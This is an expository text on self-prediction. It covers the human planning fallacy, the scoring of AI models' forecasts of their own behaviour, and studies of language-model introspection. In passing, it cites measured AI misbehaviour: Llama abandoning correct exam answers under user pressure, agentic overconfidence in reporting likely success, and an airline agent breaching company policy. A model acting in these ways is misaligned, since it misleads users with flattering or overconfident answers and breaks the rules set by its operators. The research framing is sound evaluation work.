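In the planning fallacy, people expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished in time for the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date.

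The predictions were still useful. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so the students who expected to take longest mostly did. A supervisor who knew how much this group underestimated could have added three weeks to each prediction and got a fairly good timetable.

In a second study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students name early dates to impress a researcher. They asked 104 students to predict when they would finish coursework and everyday jobs such as fixing a bicycle, and told some of them that their predictions would be checked. This made no difference. Students expected their coursework to take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. On average, they were 74% confident of finishing by the date they gave, and they met it 37% of the time.

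In a third study, students thought aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting it done, 7% were about earlier assignments, and 3% were about what might go wrong. They could remember being late before, but tended to blame temporary causes specific to that project. A delay blamed on visiting in-laws, for example, would seem to have little bearing on the next assignment.

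Repeatedly observing one's own behaviour may do little to improve predictions of it. University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* describes an experiment by the economists Anujit Chakraborty and Chad Kendall. Participants started with a dollar and chose how much of it to leave in a risky investment. They then learned how the investment was doing and could take their money out. Someone who will always pull out after bad news has no reason to consider how much they would lose by staying in, but about 60% of participants changed the amount they invested in response to that potential loss. They almost always made the right choice about whether to withdraw, yet after watching themselves do so for 20 or more rounds, they still invested as if they might not.

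In the best-fitting model, people act as though their future self will occasionally make a mistake. This model, together with a tendency to underweight payoffs people have only imagined, accounted for roughly 90% of participants. But the experiment infers people's expectations from how much they invested. Some might have correctly answered "Will you take your money out?" if asked, and then failed to use that answer when deciding how much to invest.

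### Forecasting from similar cases

The remedy for the planning fallacy is to start from how long similar projects took. Psychologists call this taking the *outside view*, as opposed to the *inside view* of working through one's plan for the current project. A more formal version is *reference class forecasting*. Suppose you think an essay will take 10 days, and your last five essays were 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10 days later than you had predicted. The median delay is 3 days, so a better forecast is 13 days. A forecast of 15 days allows for a 5-day delay, which would have been enough for four of those five essays.

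Remembering past behaviour is not enough to predict one's own conduct accurately. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. Others recalled this, then worked out what date their usual habits implied for the assignment and described how they might come to finish on that date.

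| | No reminder | Recalled past work | Linked it to the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Linking the past to the present removed the optimism, but the individual predictions were as far off as before. They were now too late about as often as too early. The change helps with budgeting for a hundred projects, but not much with predicting when any one of them will be done.

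In two studies with 322 people, Friesdorf (2020, *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*) found that those who knew they usually finished late were no less optimistic about their current project. In four further studies with 1,425 people, she took participants through reference class forecasting, and their predictions became less optimistic in three of the four.

The choice of similar cases also matters. Buehler's students remembered finishing most assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished the computer assignment several days early. If they had based their prediction for it on the earlier assignments, they would have been much too pessimistic. Outsiders can make this mistake too. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict other people's completion times, the observers relied more on past experience and overestimated.

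For good deeds, Dunning suggests predicting what other people would do and using that as the forecast for oneself. This would have lowered the students' forecast of daffodil buying from 83% to 56%, which is closer to the actual rate but still too high. The method improves the forecast for the group but doesn't identify which students will buy. It also requires some knowledge of how other people behave, which is hard to get when the situation is new.

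### Asking someone who has been there

Another remedy is to ask someone who has lived through the event instead of imagining it. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people who were not patients guessed that life on chronic dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. A person facing dialysis could therefore predict their own rating more accurately from the patients' average than by imagining the treatment.

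Comparing patients' rating of 0.56 with healthy people's ratings assumes that both groups use the scale in the same way. A patient might call a fairly bad life good because they have lowered their standards. Loewenstein and colleagues answer that the gap between the groups grew when researchers made the scale more precise, and that a gap also appears when the same people answer twice. Patients waiting for a kidney predicted their quality of life a year later, with and without a transplant. Those who didn't get one were better off than they had predicted, and those who did were worse off.

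Thinking about the rest of one's life moderated the football fans' forecasts, but it does not seem to help healthy people estimate patients' quality of life. Loewenstein and colleagues report that a wide range of similar exercises made these estimates even lower, while getting people to think about how patients adapt sometimes brought the estimates closer to what patients said.

Someone else's report can also mislead. The other person may differ from you in a way that matters, such as how much they wanted the job or how much family they have nearby. They may also misremember. Woodzicka and LaFrance warn that when women look back on harassment, dramatic responses may be easier to recall than quiet ones, and that some women may report what they wish they had done. A woman who asked around before an interview could therefore hear mostly about confrontations and form the same mistaken expectation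 she would have formed on her own.

### Predictions that change the act

Making a forecast can also cause it to come true. When Read and van Leeuwen returned with the snacks, many employees felt they ought to take what they had originally chosen. The researchers told them they could have anything, and showed them a list without their earlier choices on it. Even so, the groups that had chosen more fruit in advance took a little more fruit on the day. Among people who were full when the snack arrived, 30% took fruit if they had also been full when they chose, compared with 18% if they had been hungry.

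Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people used their earlier choice as a starting point. On this account, planning to eat an apple makes a person slightly more likely to eat one, even though most people who planned to do so gave in to temptation. The researchers noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and the differences are small. Every participant chose in advance, so the study could not show that doing so changed anything.

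In the computer assignment, by contrast, students who linked their past work to the task predicted a later completion date than the others but did not finish significantly later. So changing a prediction does not always change the behaviour. Every student in this experiment also made a prediction, so it cannot show whether they would have finished even later if nobody had asked for one.

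## How the accuracy of a self-forecast is scored

The thesis students finished about three weeks later than they had predicted, but those who expected to take longest mostly did. AI systems can likewise misjudge amounts while getting their order right, so researchers score self-forecasts in several ways. They also need to check whether an accurate forecast reflects anything specific to the model, because a good guess about AI systems in general might score just as well.

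### Running a test

The test of whether Llama would give in to a user comes from Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). They first choose a set of situations, which they call conditions, and the act they will count in each. In the Llama test, each condition was an exam subject and the act was abandoning a correct answer. They also fix the model's settings, and treat the same model with and without reasoning as two different models.

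To score a forecast, researchers run each condition repeatedly and record how often the act occurs. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) need only one run, at a temperature of 0, when they ask a model to predict a single reply. To study how replies vary, they draw 20 at a temperature of 1 and count those that share the property being forecast. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect forecast of the second letter gives "a" a probability of 70%.

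The model makes its forecast in a separate context, where it cannot see the outcome. Blandfort and Pawar describe the situation and ask the model in how many of 100 such situations it would show the behaviour being forecast, to be answered with a whole number.

A model asked what it would reply to a single prompt can ignore the question and answer the prompt. Binder and colleagues therefore ask for a property of the reply, such as its second character or whether a number is even. They also forbid a chain of thought, on the hypothesis that basic introspection does not depend on one. This also stops the model from writing out its reply first and reading the property from it. They count a refusal to predict as wrong. Otherwise a model could raise its score by predicting only when it was certain.

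The last step is to compare forecasts with outcomes. Blandfort and Pawar used some of the conditions to choose a version of their questions, then scored that version once on the remaining conditions. If someone tried twenty wordings and reported the best score on the same data, that score would be partly due to luck.

### Single replies and rates

For single replies, the obvious score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that match the outcome. It means little without a baseline. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, someone who always answers "even" will be right 80% of the time without looking at any sequence. Binder and colleagues count a self-forecaster as failing unless it beats this strategy of always guessing the commonest answer:

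$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct forecasts}}{N},\qquad \text{baseline}=\frac{\text{occurrences of the commonest answer}}{N}.$$

Rates need other measures. Let $y_i$ be the measured rate in condition $i$, $\hat y_i$ the forecast and $C$ the number of conditions. *Signed bias* is the average of forecast minus outcome, so a negative value means understatement. *Mean absolute error* ignores the direction of each miss:

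$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i),\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|.$$

The Pearson correlation measures how well forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. With $\bar y$ and $\bar{\hat y}$ as the two averages,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10%, 30% and 50% of runs in three conditions, and four forecasters try to predict these rates.

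| Forecaster | Forecasts (%) | Correlation | Signed bias (points) | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 40 | 1 | −10 | 10 |
| B | 30, 30, 30 | counted as 0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| C | 30, 50, 70 | 1 | +20 | 20 |
| D | 50, 30, 10 | −1 | 0 | 26.7 |

No single column is enough to choose a forecaster. B and D both have no bias, but B's forecasts don't distinguish between the conditions, and D's rank them in reverse order. C has a perfect correlation but a larger average error than B.

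The best choice depends on what the forecast is for. An auditor with time to test only one condition needs to know which is worst, and could correctly identify it from either A or C. A company that expects 1,000 conversations of each kind may instead want to know how many will go wrong in total. The answer is 900, which is exactly what B predicts, while A predicts 600. But A is always 10 points too low, so someone who knows this can correct it by adding 10 points, whereas no such adjustment would help B. Estimating the bias requires measuring some actual behaviour, and the correction works only if the bias is about the same in new conditions.

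The correlation for a constant forecast such as B's is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Blandfort and Pawar count it as 0, since it gives no order. Llama gave the same answer for every subject, so it scored 0. Pearson correlation is also lower for forecasts that have the right order but uneven spacing. In the example, forecasts of 0, 1 and 40 would score 0.88, but they would score 1 on Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks.

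With few conditions, a correlation can also be high or low by chance. Blandfort and Pawar's final tests have between 7 and 33 conditions for each model. With 7, two unrelated sets of numbers will often have a correlation as strong as 0.4, positive or negative, so Blandfort and Pawar rely mainly on averages across many models and tests.

### Probabilities of success

When an agent attempts a task once, it either succeeds or fails, and its forecast is a probability of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) scores such forecasts for discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance.

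The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{success}}>p_{\text{failure}})+\tfrac12 P(p_{\text{success}}=p_{\text{failure}}).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To measure calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins of similar probability. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the mean forecast $\bar p_b$ and the success rate $\bar o_b$ in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts $n_b$ in it. The *Brier score* skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

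$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar p_b-\bar o_b|,\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose an agent completes 4 of 10 tasks. One forecaster had given the four completed tasks a 90% chance of success and the other six an 80% chance. Another had given every task a 40% chance.

| Measure | 90% for successes, 80% for failures | 40% for every task |
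|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.52 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.388 | 0.24 |
| Overconfidence (mean forecast minus success rate) | +44 points | 0 |

The overconfident forecaster is more useful for deciding which tasks to hand to the agent, since a cut-off at 85% would perfectly separate the tasks the agent completes from those it fails. But the forecaster who cannot tell the tasks apart gets the better Brier score, because that score mixes calibration with discrimination. Another advantage of AUROC is that it does not depend on how many attempts succeed. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Masked by Consensus* partly because their question sets differed in difficulty.

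Changing an agent's prompt can improve its calibration without improving its discrimination, which is its ability to tell successes from failures. If an agent is overconfident, telling it to look for flaws may lower all its estimates by the same amount, which brings their average closer to the actual success rate but leaves their ranking unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues check for this by comparing how far the estimates fall on successful and failed attempts. Discrimination improves only if the estimates fall further on the failures. If they fall equally, a statistical correction fitted to past forecasts could achieve the same result.

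### A predicted spread of answers

Sometimes the question is how a model's choices will divide between options. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, give a model an ethical dilemma with two possible actions, let it reason and choose ten times, and separately ask it to predict its choice without reasoning. They compare the measured distribution $p$ with the predicted one $q$ using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

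$$\mathrm{KL}(p\parallel q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

A KL divergence of 0 means that the forecast and observed distributions are identical. If the model chooses the first action in 8 of 10 runs, a forecast of 70% scores 0.026 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.193. A forecast of 100% scores infinity because it gave zero probability to something that happened. An infinite score is a harsh penalty when the outcome consists of only ten runs.

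A low divergence might only mean that reasoning rarely changes the model's answer. Naphade and colleagues therefore also have the model answer the dilemma immediately, without reasoning or any mention of prediction. If the model's forecast is no closer to its reasoned choices than this immediate answer is, the model may just be reporting its immediate answer.

### When there is nothing stable to predict

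Measured rates are partly due to chance. If Llama's long-run rate of giving in is 20% in some subject, a test with 20 eligible questions will often put it near 10% or 30%. If its long-run rates in all subjects lay between 18% and 22%, most of the measured differences between subjects would be due to chance, and even forecasts that matched every long-run rate exactly would have a low correlation with the measured rates.

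The *noise ceiling* is the best score a perfect forecaster could get, given this random error. Let $V_t$ be the variance of the true rates across conditions and $V_e$ the variance that random error adds. The reliability of the measurements, and the ceiling $c$ on a correlation, are

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V_t}{V_t+V_e},\qquad c=\sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

Reliability is the correlation to expect between two separate measurements of the same conditions. Both measurements contain error, but a perfect forecast contains none, so the ceiling on its correlation with a measurement is higher, at the square root of reliability. If error adds as much variance as the real differences do, reliability is 0.5 and the ceiling is about 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar exclude any combination of model and test with reliability below 0.5. This rule depends only on measured behaviour, so it cannot favour one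 way of forecasting over another.

To estimate reliability, they treat each measured rate as the true one, simulate two new sets of runs, correlate them, and average the correlations over 300 such pairs. Some of the differences between the measured rates are due to chance, but the simulation is run as if they were all real, so the estimated ceiling will tend to be too high.

A correlation of 0.35 is half of what was possible if the highest achievable correlation was 0.7, but if the highest was near 1, the forecaster missed much more of what was predictable.

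Some models never misbehave in any condition, so there is no order of conditions to predict. Blandfort and Pawar also exclude these cases from their scores. That makes sense for a correlation, but it gives no credit to a model that correctly predicts "never". The exclusion also affects their average signed bias, because it removes cases in which the model could not have understated its misbehaviour, since a forecast rate cannot be below zero.

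### A second model trained on the same record

None of these scores can show where a forecast came from. If researchers train a model on thousands of examples of its own replies, it may learn to predict new ones from patterns in the examples, as an outsider could. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tune a model and a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour, then have both predict the first model's replies to new kinds of prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls them the self-trained and the cross-trained model. If their predictions depend only on the record, the two should do equally well, so an advantage for the self-trained model is evidence of privileged access.

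Binder and colleagues try to rule out three other explanations for the self-trained model's advantage. The cross-trained model may be less capable, so they swap the two models' roles and check whether the self-trained model is more accurate either way. The cross-trained model may need more examples, so they add examples until its accuracy levels off. Training may also make the self-trained model's replies less varied and therefore easier to predict, so they compare sets of replies that are equally varied before and after training.

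The control doesn't rule out similarity as the explanation for the advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an argument by Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. To rule this out, researchers would have to test outside models with different degrees of similarity to the target, and show that the target predicts itself better than the trend across those models would suggest.

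An advantage in self-prediction also doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, in addition to simulating itself. This distinction matters a great deal for theories of machine self-awareness, but much less for predicting what the model will do.

If the two models tie, the target may still have privileged access that the comparison doesn't detect. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. When two models mostly get the same questions right, a probe on the outsider's activations can predict the target's success by predicting the outsider's. They therefore scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still trained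 the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict the outsider's result and reverse it.

Naphade and colleagues use a version without fine-tuning, which takes less compute and avoids changing the behaviour under study. Each model predicts itself and all the others. But the other models have no record of a model's behaviour to learn from, so it might predict itself better than they do by using facts about itself that it picked up in ordinary training.

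*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) adds another comparison for reports about a particular run, such as the temperature setting used to generate a sentence. A fresh copy of the same model is given the prompt and the sentence and estimates the setting. If its estimate is as accurate as that of the copy that wrote the sentence, there is no evidence that that copy used information from its own run. A model forecasting in a separate context is much like the fresh copy. It shares the other system's weights but has no access to its run, so any privileged access has to come through the weights.

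### The generic-agent question

A model could also predict itself well by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar test this by keeping the information the same and asking about capable AI agents in general instead of "you". If the forecasts are no better when the question is about "you", the test gives no evidence that the model used knowledge specific to itself. The difference between the two answers also shows whether the model describes itself more favourably than other AI agents.

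A tie could also occur because a model asked about AI agents in general simulates its own response and gives that as its answer, in which case both questions would draw on self-knowledge. The wording may also matter, because "would you?" invites a statement of principle, while "how many agents would?" invites an estimate. To separate these effects, Blandfort and Pawar wrote some versions that changed only the subject of the final question, and others that also removed every "you" from the description before it. Removing "you" takes away the cue to self-simulation, though a model could still simulate itself without that cue.

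Two sets of forecasts can also correlate equally with behaviour but differ on which conditions are worst. A more direct check is to subtract a model's answer about agents in general from its answer about itself in each condition. If the question about "you" adds self-knowledge, the difference should be larger where the model misbehaves more than other models do.

### Other models' answers about themselves

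Researchers can ask several models the same question about "you" and score each model's answers against every model's behaviour. If a model has self-knowledge, its answers should fit its own behaviour best. If they fit the other models' behaviour just as well, the models are probably giving a shared description of AI assistants in the first person. Because every model gets the same wording, this method avoids a weakness of the generic-agent question.

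Blandfort and Pawar also use the average of the other models' answers as a forecast for the target. An average has less random error than one model's answer, so it could beat the target's self-forecast for that reason alone. Scoring the models in pairs avoids this problem.

A model's answers may fit its own behaviour best because it begins to work out its own response when it reads an exam question. This can influence its prediction whoever the question is about. Blandfort and Pawar call the resulting pattern an *answerer signature*. They look for it by asking model A to predict model B by name. If A's answers about B fit A's behaviour better than B's, A has used something of its own without recognising it as a fact about itself.

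### The cross-model mean

The *cross-model mean* is a prediction for one model made by averaging the measured behaviour of others. Nobody asks the target anything. It captures whatever makes a situation hard or tempting for most models, and researchers can check whether a self-forecast adds anything to it. Let $r_{fy}$ be the correlation between forecast and behaviour, $r_{fm}$ between forecast and cross-model mean, and $r_{my}$ between cross-model mean and behaviour. The *partial correlation* is

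$$r_{fy\cdot m}=\frac{r_{fy}-r_{fm}\,r_{my}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fm}^2)(1-r_{my}^2)}}.$$

If a model's forecast and its behaviour have a correlation of 0.4, and their correlations with what models in general do are 0.5 and 0.8, the partial correlation controlling for what models in general do is zero. The forecast looked moderately good only because it followed that general pattern.

A positive partial correlation means that the shared pattern captured by the mean can't fully explain the self-forecast's accuracy. It does not prove self-knowledge, because the forecast may reflect something about the situation that affects many AI systems but not the few in the average. A self-forecast can also contain self-knowledge and still be less accurate than the cross-model mean, which is calculated from other models' measured behaviour in the same conditions. Blandfort and Pawar therefore don't treat the mean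 as a score that a self-forecast must beat.

They also use it to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the cross-model mean, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the specific share is

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

Dividing the correlation by the ceiling allows for random error, and squaring the result turns it into a share of variance. With $r_{\text{pool}}=0.6$ and $c=0.9$, the specific share is about 56%. When this share is close to zero, the controls can show little, because perfect self-forecasts would be nearly the same as forecasts based only on how AI systems generally behave. Blandfort and Pawar's estimates range from about 4% for exam accuracy to about 97% for an airline agent's breaches of company policy.

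They use these figures to rank the tests, and the exact values deserve little weight because the share depends on which models are in the average. Adding a model closely related to the target would usually shrink the share, even with no change in the target's behaviour. The share is also an upper limit on what self-knowledge could explain, since a model may have quirks that recur in every run but that it cannot report.

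## Predicting a single answer

Language models may know things about themselves that an outsider could not learn from their past behaviour. The best evidence comes from asking a model to predict a single reply, almost always one of only a few words. The usual explanation is that the model simulates its reply, but some researchers dispute the evidence.

### How self-simulation would work

Suppose someone asks a model, "If you had to continue the sequence 3, 8, 14 with one number, would your output be even or odd?", and does not let it write anything before its answer. Self-simulation would take three steps:

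1. The model treats the sequence as if it were the real prompt and computes the number it would write, say 21.
2. It works out that 21 is odd.
3. It writes "odd".

The number 21 exists only as a pattern in the model's activations and never appears in the text. A language model computes each token by passing its input through a fixed series of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. The model therefore has to work out both the number and whether it is odd in a single pass. If it only arrives at 21 in the last few layers, no layers remain to check whether 21 is odd. So self-simulation should work best for replies that the model can work out quickly and properties that it can easily identify.

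A correct answer of "odd" does not show that the model simulated itself. A model that mostly writes odd numbers could have guessed, and anyone who notices that the gaps in the sequence grow by one could also get 21. Binder and colleagues propose self-simulation as the explanation for their results. They tested whether models predict themselves as well as self-simulation would allow, and better than outsiders do, but they did not observe the steps inside a model.

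### Training a model to predict itself

In 2024, Laine and colleagues tested whether models could predict their own outputs without special training. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did "somewhat well". Laine and colleagues also gave models scenarios in which two decision rules applied equally well, and asked which rule they would follow. Every model scored only slightly above chance.

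Later that year, Binder and colleagues tried to teach the skill. They fine-tuned models on 30,000 examples, each pairing a question about a hypothetical prompt with the correct answer, taken from the model's own reply to that prompt. They then tested them on six datasets left out of the training. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. On one of Laine and colleagues' tasks, which asks a model to predict its own tokens, the training raised the score from 0.26 to 0.41.

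Some of the rise in accuracy may have come from models learning to answer the questions at all, rather than from self-knowledge. Before training, they refused to answer about half of the questions, and each refusal counted as a mistake. Even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100%, because OpenAI's models sometimes give different replies to the same prompt at a temperature of 0.

Refusals matter much less when Llama 70B is compared with another model, because both were fine-tuned on the same record of Llama's replies. Llama predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted them with 31.8% accuracy. So Llama seems to have used information that was not in the record.

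### Altering the behaviour

A model trained to predict its own answers might only be recalling facts about the answers in its training data. To check, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again to change its answers to some prompts, without including any questions about what it would do. For example, a model that used to reply "cat" when asked for an animal might now reply "dog". When asked to predict the second letter of its reply, it will say "o" if it simulates itself, but still say "a" if it has memorised facts about its old replies.

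GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its forecasts had partly moved with its behaviour, even though nobody had told it about the change, but the model was less accurate than before the second round. When the researchers retrained the model more heavily, it lost the ability to predict itself. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports an apparently similar result for models trained to explain when they would refuse a request. Their explanations fitted the trained model better than the original one.

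### Why longer replies are harder

The advantage disappeared when Binder and colleagues asked about properties of long outputs, as one would expect if the models were simulating themselves. A model writing a 200-word story goes through its layers more than 200 times, and each new word depends on the ones before it. A model that has to forecast the story immediately gets only one pass. It might predict the opening word, or a choice it makes before it starts writing, but it usually can't predict an ending that depends on what it writes in between.

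They also asked models to predict whether they would change an answer if the user replied, "Are you sure?" A model was no better at predicting itself than an outsider trained on its record. The response being predicted can be very short, so length alone does not explain the failure. The model has to predict its first answer and then how it would react to a challenge, which depends on that answer.

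### Do models only predict what resembles them?

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested the objection that a model predicts itself best only because no other model resembles it as closely. If a model has special access to itself, it should predict itself better than it predicts a near-identical model, by more than the slight difference between the two would explain.

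They looked for this extra advantage in 21 openly available models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started. None had any training in self-prediction. The researchers first used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, with only one of them grammatical, and measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce:

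$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2).$$

Then they asked each model about the same sentences in words, for instance "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. Finally, they correlated each model's stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of every other model, using 294 pairs on which some models disagreed.

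A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity would predict. After adjustment for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly worse than those of most other models. A second experiment asked models which of two words better continued a text, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no right answer, so shared knowledge could not explain agreement between models. Again, models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than similarity would predict.

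This may seem stronger evidence against self-simulation than it is. A model could answer every question by working out its own reply, whichever model the question was about. It would be right about itself every time, right 95% of the time about a model that gives the same reply to 95% of prompts, and right 60% of the time about one that gives the same reply to 60%. Its accuracy would follow similarity exactly, with no extra jump for itself, even though every forecast came from self-simulation.

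However, such a model's answers would match its own probabilities almost perfectly. In the grammar experiment, no correlation between the two exceeded 0.25, even within one model. That low figure is better evidence against self-simulation than the missing jump, but it could have another cause. The questions were about English rather than about the model, so a model may have answered from its knowledge of grammar, as a person would, instead of working out which sentence it would be more likely to write. Binder's models, by contrast, had been trained to answer questions about what their own output would be.

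Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might show an advantage that the models they tested did not. All three researchers later co-wrote *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which credits Binder's team with finding evidence of privileged access in larger models after fine-tuning.

The altered-behaviour test counts against the idea that the model relies on a memorised record. It doesn't rule out similarity as the explanation, because the altered GPT-4o is also more similar to itself than to its earlier version. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that models predict themselves better because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing. For someone who only wants a good forecast, a model's similarity to itself is useful either way, though a sibling model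 might be similar enough to forecast nearly as well.

### Introspect-Bench

In March 2026, Naphade and colleagues published Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks for testing models that have not been trained in self-prediction. Two of the tasks are forecasts. In one, the model sees a creative-writing request and predicts a particular word near the start of its reply, such as the second word. In the other, it predicts which of two actions it will choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.

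Among the ten models with published scores, Llama 3.3 70B did best on both forecasts, with 60.4% on the words and 70.3% on the dilemmas. Hermes 4 405B, a much larger model, did worst on both, with 38.2% and 54.1%. The word scores are hard to judge because they have no baseline, and replies to creative-writing requests often open in predictable ways.

The remaining tasks are about the model's own behaviour but are not really forecasts. In one, the model has to identify which of several similar prompts led to a reply it had written. In the other, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word. Every model scored above 90% on the clue task, which mostly suggests that the clues were good.

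Each model also tried to predict the others. Averaged over all four tasks, models did better on themselves than the others did on them, and a gap this large would be fairly unlikely if there were no real difference (p = 0.021). This average combines the tasks, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from forecasting.

#### Could general skill explain the gap?

A model that is good at reading questions could predict its own replies better than the average outside model does, just because some of the outside models are weaker. But if every model predicts every other, that skill also raises the outsiders' average whenever the model predicts another model, so its effect should roughly cancel out over the whole group. Qwen3 235B's result supports this reading. It was by far the worst at predicting itself, yet it still predicted its own replies better than the other models did.

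Naphade and colleagues also tried to choose questions without a standard answer. They turned the models' replies into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured the similarity between the two closest replies, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.83 for the word task and 0.94 for the dilemmas. They take this as a sign that the replies were diverse, but 0.94 is a very high similarity. Two replies about the same dilemma will share most of their vocabulary even if they recommend opposite actions, so the measure is weak evidence of whether the verdicts differed.

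The controls do less to rule out similarity as an explanation. The average over the other models includes several that differ greatly from the target, and on Song's account a model should beat that average. A stricter test would compare GPT-4o's forecasts of its own behaviour with forecasts of GPT-4o's behaviour by the models most closely related to it. Introspect-Bench makes it possible to rule out general skill as the main cause, but its results are compatible with both self-simulation and similarity.

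#### GPT-5.2 and the verdict after reasoning

Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, to predict how it would decide a dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers conclude that the model has access to where its reasoning will lead before it reasons.

But the researchers compared GPT-5.2's forecasts only with its own immediate answers, not with other models' forecasts. The forecasts may have scored better just because they were more cautious. Suppose a model chooses the first action 70% of the time after reasoning, and its immediate answer gives that action a 95% chance. On the measure the researchers used, KL divergence, the immediate answer scores 0.32, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.08, although it contains no information about the model or the dilemma. The researchers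 kept only the dilemmas on which AI judges disagreed, so moderate forecasts were likely to score well. Comparing GPT-5.2's forecasts with a constant 50%, and with another model's forecasts of GPT-5.2, would show whether its own forecasts were any more informative.

#### The proposed mechanism

The researchers examined Qwen3-32B, whose activations are open to inspection, to find out what changes inside a model when it predicts instead of answering. They read off which action the model favoured after each layer. In the example they show, the prediction and the immediate answer diverged at layer 60.

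They then looked at *attention*, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. When predicting, the model spread its attention more evenly over the prompt. The researchers call this "attention diffusion" and suggest that it leads to a broader look at the dilemma, as reasoning would. To test whether attention caused the difference in the model's leaning, they copied the attention pattern from the prediction run into the immediate-answer run. This reproduced 23.9% of the difference.

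The copying shows that attention contributes to the difference, but about three quarters of the difference remains unexplained. The prompt that asks for a prediction is also longer, because it adds several sentences about a future self and its biases, and this gives the model more tokens over which to spread its attention. Even if the effect has nothing to do with length, a broader look at the dilemma could just be a better way to think about it, rather than a simulation of the model's own verdict.

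Another experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests a simple way self-prediction could develop. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model then became better at predicting its first or second word, though it had never been trained to make such predictions. Once a model has learned to answer a question with a certain word, the question's presence in a prompt may be enough to elicit that word, even when the prompt asks for a prediction.

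### Later tests on other models

Results since Binder's have been mixed. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), models performed poorly when asked to predict how difficult they would find a question, whether they would refuse to answer it, or which associations they would produce. The paper's explanation is that a language model cannot run itself and look at the result, so it has to estimate.

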